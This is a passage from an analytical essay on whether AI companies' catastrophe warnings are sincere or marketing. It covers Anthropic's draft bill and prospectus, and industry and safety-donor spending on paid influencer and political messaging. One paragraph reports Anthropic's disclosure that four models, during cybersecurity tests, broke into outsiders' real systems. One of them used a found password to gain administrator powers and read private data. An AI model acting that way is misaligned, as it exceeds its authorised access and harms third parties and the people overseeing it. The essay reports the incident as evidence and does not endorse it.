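Anthropic has since widened access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A later model, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two-thirds less than the first, and is still available only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company exploiting fear to make money would be unlikely to cut the price so fast, although AI models tend to get cheaper anyway. Restricting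 access also meant turning away paying customers. But a waiting list can be good publicity, and organisations that maintain critical software are the kind of customers an AI company would want.

Whatever Anthropic's motive, the people who maintain the software can check whether the vulnerabilities exist. If the vulnerabilities are real, Glasswing helped both its partners and Anthropic's sales.

### The case that the companies mean it

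Alexander replies that many people with no AI company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both now campaign about the danger. LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is not quite right, since Hinton worked at Google and had to leave before he began campaigning.

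The warnings are also older than the companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI catastrophe, about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. These early warnings are unlikely to have been marketing, because neither man had an AI company or product to promote.

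If talk of extinction were good for business, one would expect most technology executives to engage in it, but some have played down the risk or discouraged warnings. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need, told the New Yorker later that year that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his warnings at a 2014 meeting because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were doing harm.

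This comparison is less decisive than it looks because Nvidia profits whichever developer wins, so it gains nothing from a reputation for caution. A frontier developer, however, may win customers and recruits by seeming more careful than its rivals. The executives' statements still show that some of the people best placed to judge thought fear was bad for the industry.

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the first serious American attempt to impose binding safety rules on advanced models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If the companies were stoking fear to get rules that shut out competitors, we would expect these three incumbents to have supported the bill. Their opposition fits Kayser-Bril's view better. If the warnings are meant to keep everyone talking about the distant future, a company should issue them and still oppose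 any law that would bind it now. OpenAI's opposition therefore counts against the capture theory and for the distraction theory, a distinction that is lost when both are called "marketing".

### Sincere and useful at once

Both cases can be partly right. Rushkoff called the 2023 statement a bluff, but he also told PopSci of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Altman reportedly combined the two motives in one sentence in 2015, when he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

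Warnings can serve a commercial purpose even when they are sincere. If investors and recruits like founders who take the danger seriously, then founders who honestly do so will attract more money and staff, and the public will hear more from them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar process in science, called industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it. Founders can also deceive themselves, because believing that AI is dangerous and that only careful people should build it gives them a convenient justification for getting rich by building it.

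Evidence that a warning benefits the company doesn't prove that the speaker made it up. To find out whether the speaker believes it, we need evidence that would be less likely if they were pretending.

### A test with likelihood ratios

To judge whether a warning is marketing, a reader can use the likelihood ratio from the first section to compare two possibilities. The speaker may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, or may not believe it but find it useful to claim.

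Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out 50% confident that a speaker is sincere. The speaker then gives a public warning, which costs nothing. If the reader thinks 60% of sincere speakers and 40% of insincere ones would do this, the ratio is 1.5, and the reader's confidence rises to 60%. Now suppose the speaker supports a binding rule that would cost the company money. Perhaps 30% of sincere speakers and 5% of insincere ones would do that. The ratio is 6, which would alone raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 86%. Such support is a costly signal, meaning one that a pretender would have more reason to avoid.

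| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Support for a costly binding rule | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| Both, if independent | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 | 90% |
| Both, if pretenders plan them together | 0.18 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 82% |

The 90% figure assumes that insincere speakers who warn are no more likely to support the rule than other insincere speakers. That is doubtful, because the same communications department may plan both the warning and the support. In the last row, 10% of the insincere speakers who warn also support the rule, instead of 5%. The reader's confidence that the speaker is sincere is then 82%, compared with 86% when the speaker only supports the rule. The warning slightly lowers that confidence because it is a sign of a campaign.

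A speaker's inaction is also evidence. If the speaker warns but doesn't support the rule, the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.38 (again assuming independence), and the reader's estimate should be 52.5%, about where it started.

Even being 90% confident that someone is sincere is little evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful are the most likely to found AI companies, so sincere believers would be running them whether or not the belief was correct. The survey of researchers is somewhat better evidence about the danger because it includes people who did not choose their careers because of that belief, though they are still forecasting something that has never happened.

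### Giving up money

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. He has put the chance that AI kills everyone at roughly 80%. People sometimes resign in anger or for a better job, but someone pretending to be worried could easily have signed the agreement. His refusal must therefore be much more likely if his concern was sincere than if he was pretending.

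It applies to Kokotajlo, though. His resignation shows that someone inside OpenAI believed the danger was real, and makes it more plausible that some colleagues did too. It doesn't show what Altman believes. People who resign as he did, or as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, often accuse the company's leaders of not acting on their own warnings.

Companies can give up money as well. OpenAI's pause in training would be a costly signal if it delayed products, but outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from one the engineers needed anyway. The losses are clearer in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Trump's subsequent order to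 federal agencies and the company's designation as a "supply-chain risk", which a divided appeals court upheld in September. Anthropic has told investors that the fight could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends. This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses over some of its principles, but those principles concern what governments do with AI, and someone could hold them without worrying about extinction.

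### Backing a bill or fighting it

A company's support for a bill is credible evidence that it means its warnings only if the bill would constrain the company more than whatever would otherwise happen. Calling for "regulation" in general commits it to almost nothing. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action went further, but we can learn more about which rules a company would accept from the text of the bills it supports.

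In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Like FRONTIER,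 the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. It would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But he thinks business interests won overall.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, that the company would revise the language on state laws, and that the risk threshold came from existing California law. He defended the role of the courts by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Mowshowitz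 takes the potential for abuse seriously but wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

An insincere company would be quite likely to write a bill like this, but so might a sincere one that the government had just punished and that feared more punishment. The draft therefore lowers confidence in Anthropic's sincerity, though perhaps by less than its angriest critics suppose. It is also bad evidence for Sacks's theory, because he accused Anthropic of seeking harsh rules that would crush startups, while the draft's critics accuse the company of seeking weak rules that would spare Anthropic. The critics' complaint is closer to the story of the airline board. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicts that evaluators without standards would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest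 price.

### Warnings in a prospectus

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes the risks to investors. In its S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that the filing would be a real test of the company's sincerity. Public warnings had carried little risk and had been good for the brand, it argued, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability, and a frank one would help plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators. The article predicted that Anthropic would describe extinction risk as regulatory and reputational exposure. Anthropic used blunt language anyway, which counts in favour of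 its sincerity.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because the legal danger lies mainly in leaving a risk out, not in including one that never materializes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had also said publicly in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, although he thought the risk from current models was low. A prospectus that ignored the subject would have contradicted him. Suppose a sincere company would include the warning 90% of the time, and an insincere one with this public record would include it 75% of the time. The warning is then 1.2 times as likely to come from a sincere company as from an insincere one, so a reader who thought Anthropic 60% likely to be sincere after the public warnings would move to about 64%.

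The length of the risk section is even weaker evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the next longest in her comparison, at 50,400, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company not suspected of using doomsday warnings as marketing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that many of the risks are mundane, such as losing key staff, and that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the danger. The warning is therefore also part of the pitch to investors.

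Readers can give more weight to a company's account of past incidents than to a forecast in the same document, because the company could face serious liability for inventing or misdescribing what happened. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain an administrator's powers, altered the system's configuration and got into somebody's private data. By Anthropic's account, nothing suggested that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

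### Private words

The best evidence of what executives believe is what they say in private. In the tobacco case, private documents contradicted the companies' public statements, and many came out only because of a lawsuit. The smaller collection of private documents from AI companies is mostly consistent with their public warnings. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley as its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, possibly through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei was publicly asking for something similar nine years later, and he would have had little reason to pursue it inside the company if he were insincere.

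In the story Hedley told the New Yorker, which Alexander repeats, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection of a meeting, but it is a reason to be careful about asking whether "OpenAI" is sincere. Amodei and Brockman seem to have wanted different things from the same presentation, and one of them could have believed a warning that OpenAI published at the time while the other saw it as a sales opportunity.

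## Political messaging paid for by the AI industry

Brockman has since become one of the AI industry's biggest political donors. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single federal framework for AI to override stronger state laws. Anyone can look up their two gifts of $12.5 million, both dated 12 September 2025, but there is much less public information about messages that reach people through social media creators.

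### The money, link by link

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Its largest backers are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each gave $12.5 million that August and again in February 2026, according to *Leading the Future*, a campaign-finance tracker from Citation Needed. Four people, these two and the Brockmans, gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's committees have reported raising.

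The super PAC passes some of this money to smaller committees. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $5 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats, $5 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Voters then see the smaller committee's name, and a name like "Think Big" gives them little information. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that political committees get some of their influence from their names alone.

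The advertisements may not tell voters much either. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad, from Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI. A determined voter could trace the Utah ad from Think Big to Leading the Future and then to the donors, and infer that their main concern was probably AI rather than MAGA.

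The network's attack spending was more concentrated. It reported spending $8.2 million against candidates, nearly all of it against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI was.

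Super PACs must also report whom they pay, but those reports identify only the first recipient. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

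Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, is a dark-money group and discloses even less. It runs policy ads, and at its launch a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million by the spring (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*). It has since said that it has $50 million in cash (Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*).

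The super PAC Leading the Future would have to report any transfer to the nonprofit Build American AI, and the $13 million it passed on in the first quarter all went to political committees. People who give directly to Build American AI don't appear in public records. When the first-quarter filings came out, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, about $59 million more than Citation Needed's later count of reported contributions. The difference could consist of pledges, money in state committees or gifts to the nonprofit, but outsiders can't tell how much of each.

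| Link | What the public can find | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donors to Leading the Future | Names, dates and sums | Whether a donor is also acting for an employer |
| Leading the Future to its sister committees | Transfers and spending on candidates | Little |
| The super PACs to their vendors | The first company to receive the money | Whom that company pays |
| Donors to Build American AI | Nothing, unless they come forward | Names and sums |
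| Build American AI to marketing agencies | Its five best-paid contractors, in a tax return that arrives months after the year ends | Smaller contracts and most details of the work |
| Agencies to creators | Nothing, unless someone talks | Who took money, how much and for which posts |

Most of what anyone knows about the last two links comes from leaks, offers that went to the wrong person, and similarities between posts.

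### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. On 14 January 2026 President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. At 10:49 the next morning Brad Parscale, who once managed Trump's campaign, told his 725,000 followers on X that House Republicans "are being lied to by Democrats" about the bill. By 2:15 the following afternoon, eleven other conservative accounts had also attacked it. The twelve accounts had about 9 million followers in total, though this counts people who followed more than one account multiple times.

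Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* lists the posts and their times. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Some of the similarities it notes are weak evidence of a script, because Republicans who disliked the bill would probably have said the same things without one. For example, eight accounts talked about winning or losing the AI race, and seven wrote that the bill would strip Trump of power.

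The odder similarities are more telling. Two accounts used the exact phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two spelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. The two letters look alike on a screen but are on different keys, so two people are unlikely to make this slip separately but could easily copy it. The later poster could have copied the earlier one, but the rest of the wording differs, which fits a shared document better.

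Several posts also made the same mistake of presenting the bill as the work of Democrats, when Mast and every cosponsor were Republicans. Some claimed it would help China get chips, although it was designed to let Congress block sales. People in the same party often share opinions, but they are less likely to independently make the same false claim about who sponsored a bill. The posts appeared over more than a day, however, so the people posting could have picked up the error from each other.

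At least some of these accounts were probably working from common text. It is much less certain that anyone paid them. Model Republic suspects Influenceable, a public relations firm that reportedly paid conservative influencers $1,000 or more a post in 2025 to criticise a plan to remove soda from food-stamp benefits. Six of the twelve accounts had apparent ties to the firm's earlier campaigns, mostly because they had promoted films it marketed or defended Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, during his impeachment. But plenty of conservatives did those things without payment. To judge how strongly these ties suggest payment, one would need to know how many similar accounts had them but never mentioned the bill.

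Two of the six had labelled their posts about one film as a paid partnership, so they do take money for posts. The missing label on their chip posts is therefore slight evidence that they weren't paid for those, unless they think political posts don't need a label.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project adds, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, that one of the twelve, Gentry Gevers, had been a recruiter for Influenceable. He concedes that this is "not a smoking gun". He also describes similar posts in February against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, and says both bursts lasted exactly 27 hours. By the published times they lasted 27 hours 26 minutes and 27 hours 10 minutes, and it isn't clear why a paid campaign would keep to that length. Some of the Florida posts begin "Absolutely spot on" or "Dead right", as if replying to another post,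 which might explain part of the resemblance. Only one account, Ryan Fournier's, posted in both bursts. The Florida bill passed its first committee by 24 votes to 1.

Nvidia had the most obvious interest in stopping the federal bill, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Neither fact shows that Nvidia paid anyone. Model Republic sent a request for comment on a Friday night to Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts it could reach, and none of them answered. Laura Loomer, the best-known of the posters, has strongly denied in the past that anyone pays for her posts. Model Republic offers no evidence that Leading the Future or Build American AI was involved.

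It is also consistent with an innocent explanation, that political allies shared talking points and posted them without being paid. Even then, followers could have mistaken one person's reading of an obscure export bill for twelve independent ones.

### The SM4 campaign

The evidence for the next campaign is much better, because SM4, the influencer marketing agency running it for Build American AI, tried to hire Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers. She wrote about the offer in WIRED, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the industry, reproduces long passages of her report.

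Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 staffer said the client wanted creators to mention China and America and "why beating China is so important". The sample script began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then warned that China might get personal data "from me and my kids", and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!"

A creator could sincerely agree with all of this. Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, make the same case about China under their own names, so the sponsor may believe it too. But the message is still inauthentic in the sense used so far, even if its claims about China are all correct, because "I just learned" is a claim about the speaker's own life, and a political group wrote it for mothers to say to their followers.

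The campaign had started with women on the left who post about lifestyle and family. Build American AI said in a briefing document that it now wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and male lifestyle influencers. Their audiences might be wary of a message from Andreessen or from a super PAC that spends more on Republicans than on Democrats.

Lorenz found two examples from early April. Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sports, made an Instagram video about how AI keeps her organised, and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI was important for jobs. Both women labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. They didn't respond to WIRED's requests for comment.

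The Tech Oversight Project calls these "undisclosed influencer ads", which is partly right, because viewers could tell that somebody had paid for them but not who. Its headline also describes the network as funded by OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI.

At $5,000 each, a million dollars buys 200 videos. Nobody has published a total for the campaign, and Build American AI isn't required to publish one. The group has named itself at least once. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* mentions a post that was labeled as an ad and referred to the group. That post came from a campaign that apparently ran through another agency.

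### What the law requires

A paid post about AI policy may well be legal even if its label doesn't name the sponsor. The United States has separate disclosure rules for elections, broadcasting, lobbying and commerce, and such a post can fall outside all four.

A super PAC that buys an online ad must put its name on it. Since 2023 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign-finance law, has applied this requirement to messages "placed for a fee" on somebody else's website, app or advertising platform. While drafting the rule, the Commission dropped wording about messages "promoted for a fee", which might have covered creators who take money to post on their own accounts. In 2006 it had said that a political committee must report what it pays a blogger, but that the blogger needn't tell readers. So a viewer who wants to know whether a super PAC paid for a creator's praise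 may have to search the PAC's spending reports, where the payment could appear under the name of an agency.

Build American AI has even fewer duties, as long as its posts aren't about candidates. For a group that isn't a political committee, the Commission's disclaimer rule mainly applies to messages that urge people to vote for or against someone or that ask for political donations. "I'm Team USA!!!" does neither, and nor do the posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act. If anyone paid for those attacks, they probably had no federal duty to put their name on them.

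Johnston points out that a company buying a television ad against a bill has to say who paid for it. Online messaging lacks this requirement, and federal lobbying law doesn't make up for it, because it requires reports from people who lobby officials, not from people who pay others to persuade the public.

That leaves consumer protection law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, people who endorse a product should disclose any payment that might affect how the audience sees the endorsement. But the agency's power comes from a law against deception in commerce, and it has little authority over political opinion or genuine nonprofits. A creator paid by OpenAI to recommend ChatGPT would have to disclose the payment, but one paid by a nonprofit to say that America must lead in AI probably wouldn't. A video like Linke's is harder to classify because it mixes household tips with a view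 on policy.

Viewers also learn less from the label "ad" in politics than in commerce. Viewers of a shoe ad can usually see who made the shoes, so they need to know little else. But when a mother in a political ad says that America must win the AI race, she could be speaking for a chip company, a trade union or the Pentagon.

States can go further, as Texas did in 2024, when its Ethics Commission began requiring disclosure of paid political posts after the campaign to defend Paxton. According to Model Republic, the commission's general counsel said the practice was "not a hypothetical" and that at least one business had made a model of paying people with platforms to shape political conversations.

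### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026, Lorenz and Johnston published a joint investigation connecting two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, as the newsletter Obsolete recounts. One, "Doomers are dumb", made fun of people who worry about AI, while the other, "John Doomer", appeared to be one of those people.

John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away and called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]". He boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres. One of his posts combined a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia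 Inquirer.

If people working for the industry's political network wrote some of that rhetoric, they were manufacturing evidence against their opponents. There is no sign that the attacker ever saw the account. Its author may have meant it as parody, given the name and the dryer lint, and some readers probably took it that way. But people can still mistake a parody of a violent extremist for the real thing if they see a screenshot that leaves out the joke.

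The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* accuses the super PAC in its headline of funding the accounts, but its text describes a network of anonymous accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The description in the text would still be accurate if a contractor had run the accounts in his spare time, but the headline would be false. The newsletter also reports that Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had amplified the network's content. Sharing a post shows that they had seen it and presumably liked it, but not that they knew who wrote it or had paid for it.

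The super PAC Leading the Future had blamed a vendor for a similar embarrassment that spring. Johnston had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used Acutus, a news site with AI "journalists", against the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the site and didn't use it. "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge," it wrote, adding that it had stopped working with the vendor.

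That statement is about the news site, so it isn't an admission that a vendor ran the Doomer accounts. Leading the Future denied knowing what the vendor was doing, but confirmed that the vendor had been working for it. A sponsor can honestly deny knowing about a post it paid for, because the agencies it hires may hire others.

### Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI says it is not involved, and the Tech Oversight Project quotes Lehane as saying "That's not OpenAI." A spokesperson told WIRED in May 2026 that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future (LTF) or Build American AI. In June, OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

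Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's denial of funding. The super PAC's filings would have to list any gift from OpenAI itself, and the $25 million on record is from the two Brockmans. Trackers can obscure the difference between company and personal gifts. Citation Needed also groups contributions by company, so its ranking credits an AI company with $25 million, the same sum that the couple gave. Outsiders can't check the denial for Build American AI, because its donors are secret. In June its executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to the reporter Veronica Irwin. OpenAI denied it again. Leamer might have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, as many people in Washington do, or he might have accidentally revealed that OpenAI was a funder.

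The phrase "any other support" is harder to reconcile with what Lehane did. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane helped set up Leading the Future. He was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer at the time, and shaping policy was his job. Lehane says that he isn't involved in the group's daily work or decisions and has given it no feedback since the launch. Both accounts can be true if he helped start the group and then left it alone.

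Claims that OpenAI controls the group today rest on inference. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that, as he understood it, Lehane could shut the group down in its current form, and he invited corrections. Obsolete notes that nobody corrected him, but people may have ignored the post for other reasons. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the group resembles Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Lehane helped create. Vlasto was Fairshake's main spokesman, so he could have brought that model with him without OpenAI's help.

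There is some evidence that Leading the Future is not a front for OpenAI. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the group and the company's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". A front group would normally agree with its owner, although occasional disagreement would make it easier for the owner to disown the group.

Obsolete concludes that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation and are using intermediaries to distance the company from the dirty tricks so that employees won't object. This would explain much of the evidence above, but it is a claim about motive, and none of that evidence comes from the company's internal decision-making.

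Leading the Future can be useful to OpenAI without taking orders from it. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Brockman encouraged this association when he told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer thinks executives give in a personal capacity so that the company can take credit for a donation when convenient but still disown it if it is embarrassing.

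Build American AI could settle the question of whether OpenAI funds it by publishing a list of its donors.

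## Messaging paid for by AI safety donors

Donors who fear advanced AI also pay for messages about it. For the past decade they mostly tried to persuade elites. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that urged important institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This produced people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it did much less to persuade the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Safety groups now also pay for videos, advertisements and training for social media creators.

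### How the money reaches an audience

The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another is Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both are among the donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do the most good they can.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit if frightened customers prefer a company known for caution. Their stake might make the groups they fund too gentle with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who put his equity at risk, told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he thought many of them risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

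The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, launched a programme for creators in 2025 and has funded 30 projects. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for 20 TikTok videos at the price SM4 offered. FLI's web page for the programme, *Digital Media Accelerator*, describes AI companies as "recklessly racing unchecked", so applicants know its position. FLI advertises the programme openly, but the Inquirer doesn't report whether the funded videos have to credit it.

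In February 2026 FLI announced an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with an initial budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu's essay on AI anxiety reports that the first money went to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The two main advertisements show children on bicycles, a farmer, a carpenter and young parents, and almost no technology. FLI's announcement quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The essay accepts that her grief is real but objects that the campaign turns it into political leverage.

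FLI put its name to that campaign, but it is less clear what people learned from the accompanying individual posts. People First, the public relations firm running the campaign, recruited construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to post from a common framework, however few followers they had. Huxiu's description of the recruitment page doesn't mention how they had to label their posts.

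In 2026 the Frame Fellowship brought together about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and one who had switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. For eight weeks, at least 60% of everything they posted had to concern AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted as much as videos about extinction, and the quota didn't require a particular conclusion. Followers would still see a creator suddenly start posting often about AI, and the Inquirer doesn't say whether fellows had to explain why.

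ControlAI, a British safety nonprofit, reaches far more viewers by sponsoring other people's YouTube videos than through its own channel. The videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

SciShow credited ControlAI, and host Hank Green recommended the group at the end of the episode. The blog fromjason.xyz objects that ControlAI paid for the video itself, whereas an ordinary sponsor places an advertisement in a video the channel would have made anyway. Viewers can't tell from a sponsor credit who picked the subject or who could change the script. The Inquirer doesn't report how the video with 1.6 million views disclosed ControlAI's payment.

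Green's opinion differs from his sponsor's. He told the Inquirer that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. He has also published unsponsored interviews with people on several sides.

Safety groups can also find an audience under their own names. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit rooted in effective altruism, began making long videos about AI risk in 2025. It expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got far more. The group estimated that its first two long videos cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, including staff time.

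Other money pays for distribution. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, advertised a social media job paying $120,000 to $160,000 a year. According to Huxiu, the duties included joining discussions in comment sections and recruiting creators and clip-makers to "build the amplifier network". These duties amount to coordinated promotion, but the advertisement isn't evidence that anyone runs fake accounts.

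Philanthropies also subsidise journalists who cover AI risk. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing system in which donors pay for coverage, the coverage spreads fear, and the fear creates demand for evaluators and regulators from the same circle. A grant could have this effect even if the donor never altered a story, because it would pay for more stories about one subject. Readers can take that into account only if the outlet discloses the grant.

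### Message testing and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accuses AI safety groups of designing messages to frighten people. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, another newsletter, she says groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory ran surveys to find which stories best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction, then broke down the results by age, gender and politics. The phrase "dangerous AI" did better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" did better with Democrats.

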